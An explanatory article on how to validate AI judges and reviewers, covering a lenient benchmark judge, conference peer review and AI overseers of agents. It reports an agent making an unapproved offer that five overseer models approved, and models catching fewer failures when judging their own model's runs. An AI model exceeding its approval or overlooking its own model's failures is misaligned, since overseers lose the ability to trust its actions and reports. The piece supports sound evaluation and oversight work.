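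People also reviewed 159 of these runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people read 157 of the runs and agreed on the verdict 73.9% of the time, while the judge agreed with a reviewer 81.8% of the time. The judge did very well by the standard of matching a typical reviewer. Its errors also looked balanced, since it passed a run the reviewer had failed in 9.5% of comparisons and failed one the reviewer had passed in 8.5%.

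The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on every check in 150 runs. The judge's verdict matched theirs on 142. In the other eight, the judge passed a run that the reviewers failed. If errors in both directions were equally likely, all eight would be in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

The judge's errors had probably looked balanced because reviewers make mistakes too. When a reviewer wrongly fails a run, the judge looks lenient for correctly passing it, and when a reviewer misses a problem, the judge looks harsh for correctly failing the run. These mistakes add apparent errors in both directions, making it harder to tell whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh.

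The judge's overall accuracy of 94.7% also understates the problem for anyone who relies on its passes. It passed 73 of the 150 runs, so the eight errors make up 11% of its passes, with a 95% range of 4% to 19%. The reviewers failed 85 runs, and the judge also failed 77 of those, or 91%.

How much to trust a pass depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a judge misses 9% of bad runs and never fails a good one, about 4% of its passes are wrong for an agent that does well in 70% of its runs, compared with about 26% for an agent that does well in only 20%.

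The reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts by the time they reached full agreement. That could have swayed them towards its verdicts, so the judge may be more lenient than these figures suggest. The runs also came from only two agents, and mostly from earlier versions of the tasks.

An organiser who had measured only repeatability and agreement would have missed the judge's leniency. The judge returned the same verdict three times in a row on 98.1% of 1,057 runs. On a separate set of 60 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly stricter on individual checks but agreed with the judge on whether the run passed in 178 of 180 comparisons.

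### How the standard should change with the use

The clinical paper recommends requiring more evidence when an error could do more harm, affect more people, escape human review or be hard to reverse. The same AI reviewer can therefore be good enough for one job and not for another.

**Advice to authors** can meet the lowest standard, because authors can ignore a bad suggestion. The organiser mainly needs to know whether the useful criticisms are worth the time authors spend on the rest. Li, who opposes AI reviews in ordinary journal reviewing, is less concerned about optional ones. But if authors must answer every point, the AI needs a much lower rate of wrong and trivial criticisms, because answering a 30-point review can waste days.

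*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when a tool tells reviewers which checks a paper passed, even as optional advice, authors will do more of whatever the checks reward. They may then put less effort into things the tool doesn't measure, such as better theory.

**Sorting** means using the AI to decide which papers get close human attention. The main risk is that a good paper ends up in the pile that people barely read. Suppose the AI puts 7,000 of 10,000 papers in that pile, and people carefully review a random 300 of them. If 6 of the 300 deserved acceptance, the estimated share for the whole pile is 2%, with a range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 50 to 300 papers. If the organiser thinks that is too many, they could send more papers to the reviewers.

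If an AI evaluator will be one vote among several, it should be compared with a held-out reviewer. Its mistakes also shouldn't overlap much with the other reviewers' mistakes, because even an accurate vote adds little if it repeats one the panel already has.

**A final decision** by an AI should meet the standard of the committee the AI replaces. Much of that decision can't be tested against known answers. Wang and colleagues classify ten common reviewing criteria by whether anyone can establish the right answer when the decision is made. They think this can be done relatively reliably for only one, whether the paper reports everything it should. Technical correctness is partly checkable, while novelty, importance and fit with the venue are not. It would be reasonable to let an AI reject papers with missing sections, provided that authors can appeal. Its judgments of importance can be tested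 for agreement with people's judgments, but not for correctness.

**Oversight of AI agents** needs a fixed limit, because harmful actions are rare and some can't be undone. Suppose an overseer handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it lets one harmful action through each day and blocks about 100 harmless ones. If one harmful action a day is too many, the overseer isn't good enough, even if a person would do no better. Showing that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions takes about 300 harmful test cases with no misses.

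An overseer's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as on the model. Barres and colleagues gave five models 446 runs without the list of checks and asked them to decide whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the models objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the benchmark's judge had failed. The fifth, GPT-6.2 Astra, objected to 69% of them, but also to 30% of the runs that the judge had passed.

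Three of the models were also worse at catching failures when the agent was the same model as the judge, by 24 to 33 percentage points after adjusting for how often other judges caught the same failures. In the advertiser task, the agent made the unapproved offer in two runs. The five models read each of those runs three times and approved of the agent's day every time. An organisation that relies on an AI overseer should therefore write down what the agent may not do, and test the overseer on failures by the agent it will oversee.

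### A worked example

A hypothetical conference assigns three human reviewers to each paper but can't find enough of them for next year. It wants to replace two of the three with AI models, A and B. An area chair will still make each decision.

The organisers set their limits before running any tests. The AI can be at most slightly worse than a human reviewer at predicting other reviewers' scores. It must also catch at least half of the planted errors, because the organisers' own reviewers catch so few that matching them would be too low a standard. The AI has to meet each limit even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error.

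To measure agreement, the organisers take first-round scores from 1,500 random submissions and compare the AI's score and a held-out reviewer's score with the average of the other two reviewers' scores. To test how well reviewers catch known errors, they plant a serious error in half of 400 recent preprints. Two volunteers and both models review each preprint, and experts check every objection to the unaltered half. The organisers also run a swap test on 400 papers and have the AI score another 50 papers ten times each.

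The table shows model A's results, except for the last row, which compares A with B. Model B did about as well on the other checks.

| Check | Human baseline | AI result | Limit set beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: correlation with two other reviewers' average | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.05 | no more than 0.05 below the baseline | pass |
| Planted errors caught | 30% ± 5 | 62% ± 7 | at least 50% | pass |
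| Sound papers wrongly flagged | 6% ± 2 | 8% ± 4 | at most 15% | pass |
| Prestige effect, in points out of 10 | not measured | 0.05 ± 0.06 | at most 0.15 | pass |
| Repeatability: standard deviation of repeated scores | not measured | 0.40 ± 0.03 | at most 0.50 | pass |
| Shared error: correlation between two reviewers' misses | 0.10 ± 0.14 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | at most 0.25 | **fail** |

The AI's correlation is 0.06 higher than the held-out reviewer's, with a margin of error of 0.07. The true difference could therefore be slightly negative, so the organisers can't say the AI is better, but they can rule out that it is worse by 0.05 or more. They don't use AltRA-Test because single reviewers at this conference correlate at only about 0.17, which is below the test's minimum.

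Two rows have no human baseline because the conference hides authors' names from its reviewers and no reviewer scored the same paper twice. The organisers used fixed limits for these rows instead. They set a low limit on prestige bias because a small bias can decide many borderline papers when scores are as steady as this AI's.

#### What follows from the failed check

Model A missed 38% of the planted errors and model B missed 40%. If their misses were independent, both models would miss the same error on 0.38 × 0.40 = 15% of the altered papers. In the test, both missed it on 27%. The correlation between their misses is

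(0.27 − 0.38 × 0.40) / √(0.38 × 0.62 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.50

The organisers calculated the correlation using only the altered papers. Including the sound papers would have raised it, because both models make more mistakes on altered papers than on sound ones.

To see how many serious errors go uncaught because of the overlap, the organisers estimate how many at least one member of each possible panel would catch if the AI's misses were unrelated to people's.

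| Panel | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|
| Three people | 61% |
| Two people and model A | 81% |
| One person and both models | 81% |
| One person and both models, if the models' misses were independent | 89% |

On its own, model B catches twice as many errors as a person. But once model A is on the panel, the panel catches no more errors if B replaces a second person, and it loses a human opinion on the paper's importance. The conference therefore replaces only one reviewer with model A and keeps two people on every paper. It also uses the test data to check the assumption that people and the AI miss different errors.

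Raising the limit on shared error to 0.6 because everything else passed would defeat the purpose of setting it beforehand. The organisers may look for another model whose misses overlap less with A's, but they should test the chosen one on new papers. If they try enough models on the same 400 preprints, one will eventually pass by luck. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* similarly advises developers to adjust a judge's instructions on different data from those they use to check it.

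The conference is still short of reviewers, because it planned to save two reviews per paper and can save only one. It could use model B to give authors optional advice before submission, where the model's overlap with model A does less harm.

### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the model version, instructions and kind of work tested, so changing any of them requires a new test. The clinical paper cites an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which the judge went from confirming 9.3% of suspected errors to confirming 79.0% when only its instructions changed.

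Organisers can't always postpone changing model versions. Zubeldia and colleagues note that developers will eventually withdraw the commercial models used in their benchmark. An organiser should therefore test the replacement while the old version is still available, so that both can review the same papers.

An AI evaluator's reliability can change when the submissions change, even if the AI stays the same. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader. Measured against one expert's grades, its winning rate was 0.60 on human-written solutions, enough to pass, but 0 on AI-written ones. These rates are rough because there were only five human graders. Still, a conference that validated its AI reviewer on papers from before authors used AI heavily has reason to repeat the test.

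Authors also adapt to the evaluator. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. If many authors do this, a cutoff set last year will let through too many papers.

To find out what has changed, the organiser needs to test the AI on both old and new papers. The AI should regularly review a fixed, private set of papers with known answers. If its results on that set change, the AI has changed. If they stay the same but people disagree with it more often on a random sample of new papers, the submissions or the reviewers have probably changed. The people who check the new papers should judge them before seeing the AI's verdicts.

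Organisers should compare each new version of an AI evaluator with the original human baseline as well as with the previous version. If they allow each version to catch up to 5 percentage points fewer errors than the one before, the fifth version could catch 20 points fewer than the first without any version failing a test.

An organiser also has to plan for a version that fails. A conference can go back to three human reviewers if it has kept enough of them available. But switching off an overseer that blocks an AI agent's harmful actions may be more dangerous than leaving a flawed one running, so the organisation should test its fallback, such as human approval of every risky request, before deploying the overseer.
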